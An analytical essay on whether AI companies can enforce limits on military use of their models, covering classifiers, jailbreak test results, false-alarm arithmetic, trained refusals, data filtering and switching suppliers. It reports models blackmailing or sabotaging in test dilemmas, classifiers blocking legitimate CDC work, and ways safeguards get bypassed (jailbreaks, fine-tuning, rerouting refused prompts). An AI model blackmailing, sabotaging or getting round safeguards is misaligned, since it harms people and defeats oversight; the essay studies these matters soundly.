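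OpenAI's answer to much of this is to have cleared staff "in the loop". The phrase could mean that a person approves each answer, reads a sample afterwards, or is available to answer users' questions. Approving each answer seems unrealistic on a busy service. OpenAI's post says its safety researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds closer to advice than approval. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff days after the deal that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of the technology.

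Anthropic had no reviewers of this kind inside the Pentagon, but it may have proposed something similar. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions, but the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policies. Anthropic would have learned of a use this way only if the Pentagon chose to call, and no technical control would have stopped an officer from going ahead without calling.

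### What Microsoft learned without reading customer data

A supplier that cannot read prompts may still learn something from its own business records. Microsoft relied on such records in 2025, when it withdrew services from a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

The Guardian and two partner outlets reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process intercepted phone calls. The unit was intercepting vast numbers of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank every day, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* recounted that the unit kept the calls in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the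 company announced a review on 15 August.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had not opened the ministry's content. Its investigators looked at financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

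These records can show how much a customer stores, where, and which services it pays for, but not whether the files are recorded phone calls or routine backups. Microsoft got an explanation of what the files were from The Guardian, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The business records then helped the company check a specific allegation. They might not have prompted suspicion on their own, and Smith did not claim that they had.

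Microsoft also acted late, about seven weeks after the article appeared. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. When Microsoft stopped supplying the service, the customer still had its data and apparently had another supplier in mind.

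An AI company on a classified network would probably learn less than Microsoft did. Microsoft sold the service and could examine its own accounts, whereas a company that sells through a contractor may not receive usage figures for each military unit. Journalists would also find it harder to reach sources who know about a classified programme. And Microsoft could switch off the subscriptions, which Anthropic could not have done with Claude Gov.

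### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI cites cloud hosting as one reason the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, but not as a reason the Pentagon cannot use them for mass surveillance, presumably because surveillance can be run from cloud servers.

OpenAI's national security chief argued that, with access limited to the cloud, OpenAI's models "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". The official's premise, posted on X and quoted in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, was that autonomous systems "require inference at the edge", meaning that the model must run on the device itself. An enemy can jam a weapon's connection, so a weapon that must keep choosing targets by itself needs a model on board.

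*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's drones and other unmanned systems. Most of them become useless when electronic warfare (such as jamming), terrain or distance cuts that link. A military that wants a drone to find and attack targets without any connection will need software that runs on the drone, which OpenAI has declined to provide.

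But a model can select the targets before the drone loses its connection. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself once a person has chosen the target, according to Transformer. Just Security reported that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. If a model in a data centre selected the target instead, and software passed that selection to the drone without anyone checking it, no human would have chosen the target, even though the large model stayed in the cloud.

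A remote model could also stay involved during the attack if the connection holds. OpenAI offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to its models without a person typing them. According to Transformer, drones of the kind flying in Ukraine already use a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer for split-second judgments and do everything else in the cloud.

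Anthropic had rejected a compromise much like OpenAI's. It considered the boundary between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to The Atlantic's account of the negotiations, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Drones can now work through mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The military also has a reason to keep its drones connected whenever it can, because the most powerful models run in the cloud.

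OpenAI could reply that no military would control an attack with a remote model if an enemy could jam the link, but a military could still use the model to choose targets an hour earlier. A better reply is that cloud hosting sends every request through OpenAI's safety stack, whereas the company couldn't see how a model on a drone was used, just as Anthropic couldn't with Claude Gov. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, hosting at least gives it a chance to notice how the model is being used.

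That chance may be small. A source with knowledge of the companies' negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack, as Transformer reported. They could not do so in the example of the officer's ranking of vehicles, because the review would take place after the answer had left the system. The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considers legal. This contradicts OpenAI's claim of "full discretion", and the published clauses don't settle which account is right.

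OpenAI might also argue that a weapon is not autonomous if people check the model's choices, but then the military's procedures, not the server's location, would be keeping the weapon under human control. US military officials confirmed the use of AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

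Human review can also be superficial. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* interviewed Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's summary of the conversation identifies the real risk as "generals over-trusting their dashboards" more than killer drones. A cloud-hosted model can feed such a dashboard as easily as one running elsewhere.

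Cloud-only hosting reliably prevents a weapon from carrying an OpenAI model and continuing to use it after losing contact. It doesn't prevent a model from directing a weapon from a data centre, which OpenAI's red line also covers. To enforce that part of the red line by technical means, OpenAI would need a classifier or a model that could detect, from a request like the officer's, that nobody was going to check the list, and then block or refuse the request.

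## Can a classifier tell a forbidden use from a permitted one?

OpenAI's account of its Pentagon agreement gives no figures for how often its classifiers catch a forbidden request or stop a permitted one. The best public evidence comes from a different task, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which classifiers now do fairly well. But a request for a nerve agent recipe is forbidden because of its content, while a request to sort phone records may be forbidden because of the user's purpose, which is much harder for a classifier to assess.

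### From a written rule to a score

A classifier learns a rule from examples, so its developers first have to turn the rule into examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described how Anthropic does this in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of harmful and harmless categories (separate from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude). In the chemical weapons version, the harmful categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

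A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote requests and answers for each category. Each example took its label, harmful or harmless, from its category. The researchers reworded and translated the examples for variety, added simulated attacks, and trained other language models to predict the labels. One resulting classifier scores the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score with every word or part of a word so the system can cut off an answer partway through.

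The supplier has to choose a threshold score above which the system blocks a request. The detection rate is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype strongly favoured security, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

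### Results on weapons

A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly every forbidden request in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find one for that prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

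A later version was much more usable. In a test with simulated attacks, it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, where harmless requests look more like harmful ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the system at Anthropic. The new classifier scores each answer together with its prompt, since an answer can seem harmless by itself. To save money, a probe of the model's internal activity screens everything and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This costs about a fortieth as much as having a large classifier check every exchange.

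Over a month of live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and made some 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and nobody got usable answers to all eight test questions. One discovery is too few to estimate precisely how often such weaknesses turn up. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the older type, which refused just 0.073% of traffic, so the new design seems to account for only part of the drop in refusals since 2025.

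Outside testers have had more success getting through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models with the companies' cooperation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. Jailbreaks became harder to find over time, taking 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributed the improvement to companies' spending on defences. In general, more capable models were not much harder to break.

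In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May its staff had also extracted hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

Suppliers' models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what a low-effort attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking them this way would cost more than $14,000. Google and xAI have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, though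 the safeguards there may differ from the ones FAR.AI tested.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single attack would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't.

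These tests mostly measure how well a safeguard resists someone trying to defeat it. An analyst in a surveillance programme might not need to defeat it, because an ordinary request could pass unflagged. The safety index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on 1 December comes a little closer to this problem, because it scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. But a test of this kind needs requests that its makers can label in advance as harmful or harmless.

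### Forbidden content and forbidden purpose

A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever receives it, so a classifier can block it without information about the user. AISI suggested that misuse with few innocent applications may be easier to defend against for this reason. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, the speaker said that breaking one model's safeguards on biological misuse took about five hours, and AISI has often found safeguards in other categories much easier to break. The difference may partly reflect investment, because companies have put the most effort into safeguards against biological misuse.

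Another advantage of weapons classifiers is that they don't have to catch everything. Making a weapon takes many steps, and one missing answer can ruin the project. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is about 0.6%. A surveillance programme doesn't depend on every query. If a filter blocked 60% of its searches at random, the programme would still have the results of the other 40%.

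Even in biology, a request's content doesn't always show whether it is harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. But in August 2026 the classifier was still diverting professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

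Broad blocks of this kind also stop lawful government users. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

Hacking is closer to the Pentagon's case. A security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to help break into a server. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The prompt can't establish either, so Anthropic aimed to block such requests until it could better limit access to people it trusted. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin".

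On tests of hacking skill, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as the weaker model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request. So a classifier can reliably detect that a request is about hacking, but it can't establish whether the hacking is authorised.

When the content doesn't show whether a use is permitted, Anthropic blocks the whole topic or restricts it to approved users. Neither would work well as a limit on military surveillance. An intelligence office would want a model largely for sorting records about people, so blocking the topic would make the product nearly useless. Checking identities wouldn't help much either, because all the users are authorised government staff, and the same analyst might work on both a lawful inquiry and a forbidden programme.

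Here is an invented query: "From this file of phone locations, list every phone that was at the community hall on both Tuesday evenings, and show where each one spent the night." Military investigators with a court order might send it to find witnesses to two arson attacks on the army depot next door. An office that had bought the data might send the same query to identify people who attend anti-war meetings.

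Telling these apart requires knowing where the data came from, who approved the search, how many other halls the office was checking, and what it planned to do with the list. The prompt may include none of this. OpenAI's contract terms make this even harder, because they prohibit domestic surveillance only when it is intentional.

The analyst could state a purpose or cite the court order, but the classifier couldn't check whether the statement was true. A supplier could build a system that requires a case number and compares it with a register of approved searches. The Pentagon would have to keep that register and give the supplier's software access to it.

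More training data would not solve the problem either. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who send this query, with similar files, works for a forbidden programme (another invented figure). A perfectly calibrated classifier would give all 1,000 copies of the query the same score, 0.1%, so the system would block all of them or none, wherever the supplier set the threshold.

Some surveillance requests are less ambiguous. "Rank these Americans by how strongly they criticise the president" reveals a good deal about its purpose, and a classifier could learn to flag requests like it. A supplier can therefore expect to catch some forbidden requests, but it can't infer how many from the results on weapons.

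### Why most alarms may be false

Forbidden requests are probably rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. In the first worked example, which is invented, a supplier handles a million prompts a day, 100 of them forbidden. Its classifier catches 95% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones (0.5% of 999,900), so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

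If the classifier blocks what it flags, about 5,000 permitted requests fail every day. If it only alerts reviewers, and each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take about 425 hours. That is a full day's work for more than 50 people, all of whom would need security clearances if the network were classified.

The table varies the example. All the figures are invented, and the detection rate is 95% throughout.

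| Forbidden prompts in a million | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | about 4,950 | 66% |

A false positive rate of 0.05% is probably too optimistic for surveillance, although it matches the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged. Few people who use a commercial chatbot ask about anything close to biological weapons, so most of what a weapons classifier scores is easy to classify. In an intelligence office, much of the permitted work is finding people and tracing their contacts. A surveillance classifier would have the same trouble with that work as the 2025 classifiers had with chemistry questions, but more often. The 5% row might be closer to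 the truth, though that is a guess.

The last row is more encouraging because most alarms are correct when a forbidden programme sends 10,000 prompts a day, even with the same classifier. Mass surveillance is more likely than occasional abuse by one analyst to produce that much traffic. But 5,000 permitted requests would still trigger alarms every day, and a military customer might not tolerate a system that blocked them all.

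### What pooled logs can reveal

A classifier that is nearly useless on single prompts can still help distinguish forbidden from permitted use over many prompts. In the second worked example, also invented, a classifier flags 2% of queries from a forbidden programme and 0.5% of queries from ordinary work. It would fail as a filter because it misses 98% of the forbidden queries, but 1,000 queries from the programme would produce about 20 flags, compared with about 5 from 1,000 ordinary queries.

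That gap is hard to explain by chance, because if flags were independent, ordinary work would produce 20 or more in 1,000 queries less than once in a million times. A single flag multiplies the odds that a query belongs to the forbidden programme by only four, but 20 flags in 1,000 queries multiply the odds by more than 300,000.

Suppose the supplier's million daily prompts come from 1,000 offices sending 1,000 each, and the supplier investigates any office with 15 or more flags in a day. It would catch the forbidden programme on about nine days out of ten. It would also open an unnecessary investigation every four or five days, which is far easier to manage than 5,000 false alarms a day.

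These calculations assume that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they tend to cluster. A counterintelligence team might spend months on a foreign spy ring whose members live near Americans, and the team's queries could set off the same false alarm every day. Its alarm count would then look much like the forbidden programme's. A high count is a good reason to ask what an office is doing, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing.

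The supplier also has to know which queries belong together. If a contractor's platform sends every request through one shared account, the supplier can't tell the programme's 20 flags from the thousands raised by other offices. Somebody also has to keep the logs and let the supplier use them, which classified networks and government data rules may prevent. Daily totals for each office would be enough for the first warning, so a customer could share those and keep the prompts secret, but Anthropic doesn't get even the totals from Claude Gov.

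On its commercial services, where it has more access, Anthropic has caught surveillance by governments and private companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in one case the Chinese government used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and to pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In June Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet operational.

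These cases are good evidence that a supplier can sometimes recognise a surveillance project. They don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar projects Anthropic missed. The clues may also have been stronger than they would be inside the Pentagon. Someone building a spying platform with a model's help has to describe what the platform should do, whereas an analyst using an existing database can ask for one search at a time.

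Even with access to the logs, a supplier may have to act without knowing the user's purpose. Anthropic cut off a group of researchers in 2026 because their activity looked like bioweapons research and they had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company did not know whether they meant harm. It could accept the risk of acting on suspicion with users like these, but cutting off a military headquarters on the same evidence would be a much bigger step, and the headquarters might well be doing something the contract permits.

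### Tests of surveillance and targeting

The main public testing programmes have concentrated on dangers other than surveillance and targeting. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Gray Swan's nine risk areas include data protection and harmful manipulation, but none is named surveillance or targeting. AISI's list of posts from its red team, the staff who attack models to test them, had no title on either subject as of 23 November 2026. The companies or the Pentagon may have run tests on these subjects privately.

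*ARMOR 2025* comes closest to testing this, but every question in it has a lawful answer, so it can't show whether a safeguard would catch a forbidden use.

A proper test for surveillance would need realistic sequences of queries, some from lawful inquiries and some from forbidden programmes, including pairs with identical wording. It would measure detection and false positive rates for single prompts and for a week or a month of queries from the same office. The ordinary queries in the test would have to resemble the customer's own, because false positive rates from a public chatbot are a poor guide to the rates at an intelligence office. The Pentagon has the records needed to build that part of the test, so OpenAI would need its cooperation.

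Targeting would need a different design, because pooled logs would come too late to stop a strike. The testers could give a classifier the same list of possible targets from two systems, only one of which has an officer check the list. To have any chance of telling the systems apart, the classifier would need information about the software that receives the answer, and the supplier would need a way to verify that information.

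## Can the choice of model carry a limit?

A classifier runs outside the model, so whoever operates the platform can usually switch it off. A limit built into the model stays with it wherever it is deployed, as Claude Gov's trained refusals did.

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests. It can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide little help even when it doesn't refuse. A supplier that makes several versions of a model can decide which ones a customer gets. How well these measures work depends on the use and on what other models the customer can get.

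### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, does not teach the model to refuse anything reliably. They then train it on examples of how it should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document that describes the behaviour they want and guides this training.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to TechInformed, Anthropic uses the document to create training material, including sample conversations, answers that fit those values and rankings of possible answers.

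Askell and colleagues explain most of their rules because they expect a model to apply reasons to new situations better than bare commands. In their example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help when a user brings up emotions, even when that doesn't serve the user, may also learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the user's needs. By the same logic, a model that has learned why mass surveillance is harmful might refuse to help with a kind of surveillance programme that its training never covered.

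A drawback of this approach, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge, is that judgement is harder to predict than a rule. Unpredictability was one of the Pentagon's complaints. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official argued in February that it was unworkable for Claude to block applications unexpectedly.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their authority. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) reserves the highest level for rules that no customer or user can override, mostly bans on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, physically harm people or break the law. Customers can change many of the defaults below that level.

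The same version says OpenAI's models should never facilitate mass surveillance and applies this "across all deployments of our models". But the statement appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. It is more clearly a company policy than something the model learns to do. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and the changes summarized in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance.

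### Do these documents cover military models?

Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and noted that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. They didn't name Claude Gov, the military version, but it is an obvious candidate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial product's protections, so it probably inherits part of the commercial model's training, though outsiders can't tell which part.

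Nossel, in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, describes one Claude with firm ethical constraints and another that will do "just about anything the Pentagon says". The second description goes too far, since the appeals court took the trained restrictions seriously enough to count them against Anthropic. But she is right that the published constitution is a poor guide to the military model.

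OpenAI's position is also unclear. In July 2026 the company published principles for national security work, which also apply to its existing work with the Pentagon (OpenAI, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). The principles list "model behavior specifications" among the possible safeguards but don't identify the specification a military model should follow.

The choice of training document could change what the model refuses. The Model Spec's statement on mass surveillance is unqualified. In the July principles, OpenAI opposes domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and monitoring used to retaliate against people for exercising their rights or to disadvantage them using sensitive traits. A model trained on the July wording might therefore help with a very large surveillance programme if the government appeared to have authorised it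 and set some rules.

The two would probably differ on targeting as well. The July principles allow uses related to targeting, with heightened scrutiny, and don't require a human decision on every action a system takes. The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Regardless of what happened to the wording on "minimal refusal rates", a model for military planners would have to refuse less often than the public one.

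Experiments suggest that the specification underlying a model's training has a large effect on its values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A customer that wants fewer refusals therefore has good reason to ask for influence over the specification. Breunig (2026), in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*, predicted that many militaries will insist on influencing and auditing this stage of training, though he doubted that this was what ended Anthropic's negotiations.

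### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the general commercial version of Claude. Anthropic brought in the government and outside partners so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise", according to evidence the district court quoted. During contract negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved".

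Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in their case against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC considered the restrictions malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The refusals ended because Anthropic wanted them to. It had no objection to a public health agency studying disease, but its safeguards had applied to the agency as they did to any other customer. The incident is good evidence that a model's built-in limits can stop government staff from doing legitimate work, and that a supplier can relax them for a customer it trusts. It is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute where the supplier wants to keep the limit and the customer wants it removed.

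### How far the training carries over

A supplier can't train a model on every request a military might send, so the model's refusals have to extend to situations its training never covered. Anthropic researchers studied a related problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

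Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice worked as well with about 1/28 as much data. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

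Training directly on cases like the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A supplier that trained a model on a list of forbidden surveillance requests and then tested it on similar requests could easily overestimate how well the limit would work.

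The study supports Anthropic's view that models generalise better from reasons than from examples alone. It doesn't show that a model would refuse an intelligence analyst. The tests measured whether a model would do something wrong on its own initiative, whereas the analyst would be an authorised user giving it an ordinary task. Like a classifier, the model also usually can't check who approved the search or what the analyst will do with the answer.

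Military systems may also differ from the settings in which a model learned to behave well. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and that training carried over badly to tasks that involved using software tools. Adding tools to the training helped considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when a fictional scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A defence contractor might well run a model inside its own software under a different name, though nobody has published a test of whether this weakens refusals in practice.

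In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges similar problems with its own models. It writes that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation, and that no training can cover every case that arises in real use. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside test, compared 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their developers' own guidelines and found consistent gaps. Those models are now old and the companies have since improved their training, so the size of the gaps matters less than the fact that all three companies had them.

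### Leaving knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain it, even to a user who gets past every refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing biology texts from the training data of small language models.

The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". It cut about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

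The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them further on text related to biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the usual methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

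The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if the prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood every combination of attacks.

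The ability to hack would probably be harder to remove than knowledge of biology, because it depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. A developer could remove texts about attacks, but removing the model's grasp of software would ruin a product that people buy to write code.

Surveillance is even less suited to this approach. Tom's Hardware described the practice Anthropic objected to as using AI to assemble scattered and often superficial information into a profile of a person. To do this, a model has to read records, notice that two entries refer to the same individual and summarise what it finds. An auditor uses the same skills to match invoices with bank statements, and a hospital uses them to merge duplicate patient files. A developer couldn't remove these skills and keep the model's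 other abilities just by leaving texts about surveillance out of the training data.

The analyst also supplies the sensitive information. In the earlier example of the community hall, the phone locations are in the file submitted with the query. The model doesn't need to have learned anything about the people in that file, so filtering its training data would have no effect.

Picking targets from surveillance reports is similar, because it mostly involves reading, comparing and ranking. A developer could perhaps leave specialised texts on weapons and tactics out of the training data, but a military customer could put its own manuals in the prompt. The customer would also have little reason to buy a model that knew nothing about war.

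### Giving customers different versions

Filtering applies to a model from the start, so a supplier that wanted to sell both filtered and unfiltered versions would ordinarily have to pretrain two models. A method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* may be cheaper. It confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to separate modules inside a model, which the developer can switch on or off. The developer could then give a public health agency access to the biology module but switch it off for ordinary customers.

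Suppliers already offer different models to different customers. OpenAI has expanded access to its GPT-Rosalind model for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence. Restricting access makes sense when the danger is that the wrong person will get a capability, but it does much less to limit what a trusted customer might do. The Pentagon is the kind of customer that qualifies for restricted models.

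A supplier could still withhold a version that a particular use requires, as OpenAI does by not supplying models for edge devices. It could also decline to make a model that refuses fewer requests. Either decision limits use only as long as the customer can't modify the model it has or find a substitute.

A customer that holds a model's weights has more freedom than one that sends requests to the supplier's servers. The supplier can replace or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall a copy on the customer's machine, so the customer can keep running an old version for as long as it likes. The customer may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's own examples). Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the person doing it doesn't intend to remove them.

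A contract can prohibit fine-tuning, but then the limit depends on a promise again, and the supplier may be unable to check whether the customer has kept it. If the weights are openly published, the customer may have no contract with the supplier. Fine-tuning should restore missing knowledge less easily than it removes refusals, if the results from *Deep Ignorance* also apply to larger models.

### Which suppliers does the Pentagon have now?

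The Pentagon no longer depends on one company. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, announced on 1 May 2026: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. DW counted seven because its list omitted Oracle.

Curry (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia would provide models, while Amazon and Microsoft would provide infrastructure. DW described Reflection as a startup that makes open-source AI. If Reflection gives the Pentagon the weights of its models, the military could have at least one model that it can run and retrain without anyone's help.

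An agreement doesn't prove that the military is using a company's model for classified work. The best evidence of actual use comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude had been the main model on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had switched away from it months earlier. Michael said Maven users had tried both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

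The Pentagon is doing the same on its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and said that getting several was now the "number one idea". His stated reason was that the leading model keeps changing, but having several also helps the Pentagon when one refuses a request.

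### When another model will answer

Replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon began testing rival models with 25 "power users" in early March, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Six months later, about a tenth of the classified work still hadn't moved. During those months, Anthropic's refusals could still have hindered a use the military wanted.

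Switching is much faster when several models are available on the same platform. A user whose request fails on one model can paste it into another, and software can do this automatically. Fox Business reported that Anthropic found a case of researchers using an outside platform that sent rejected prompts to another AI model. GenAI.mil users might still have to copy some requests by hand, since an official complained to Vincent in September that the platform gave users no API.

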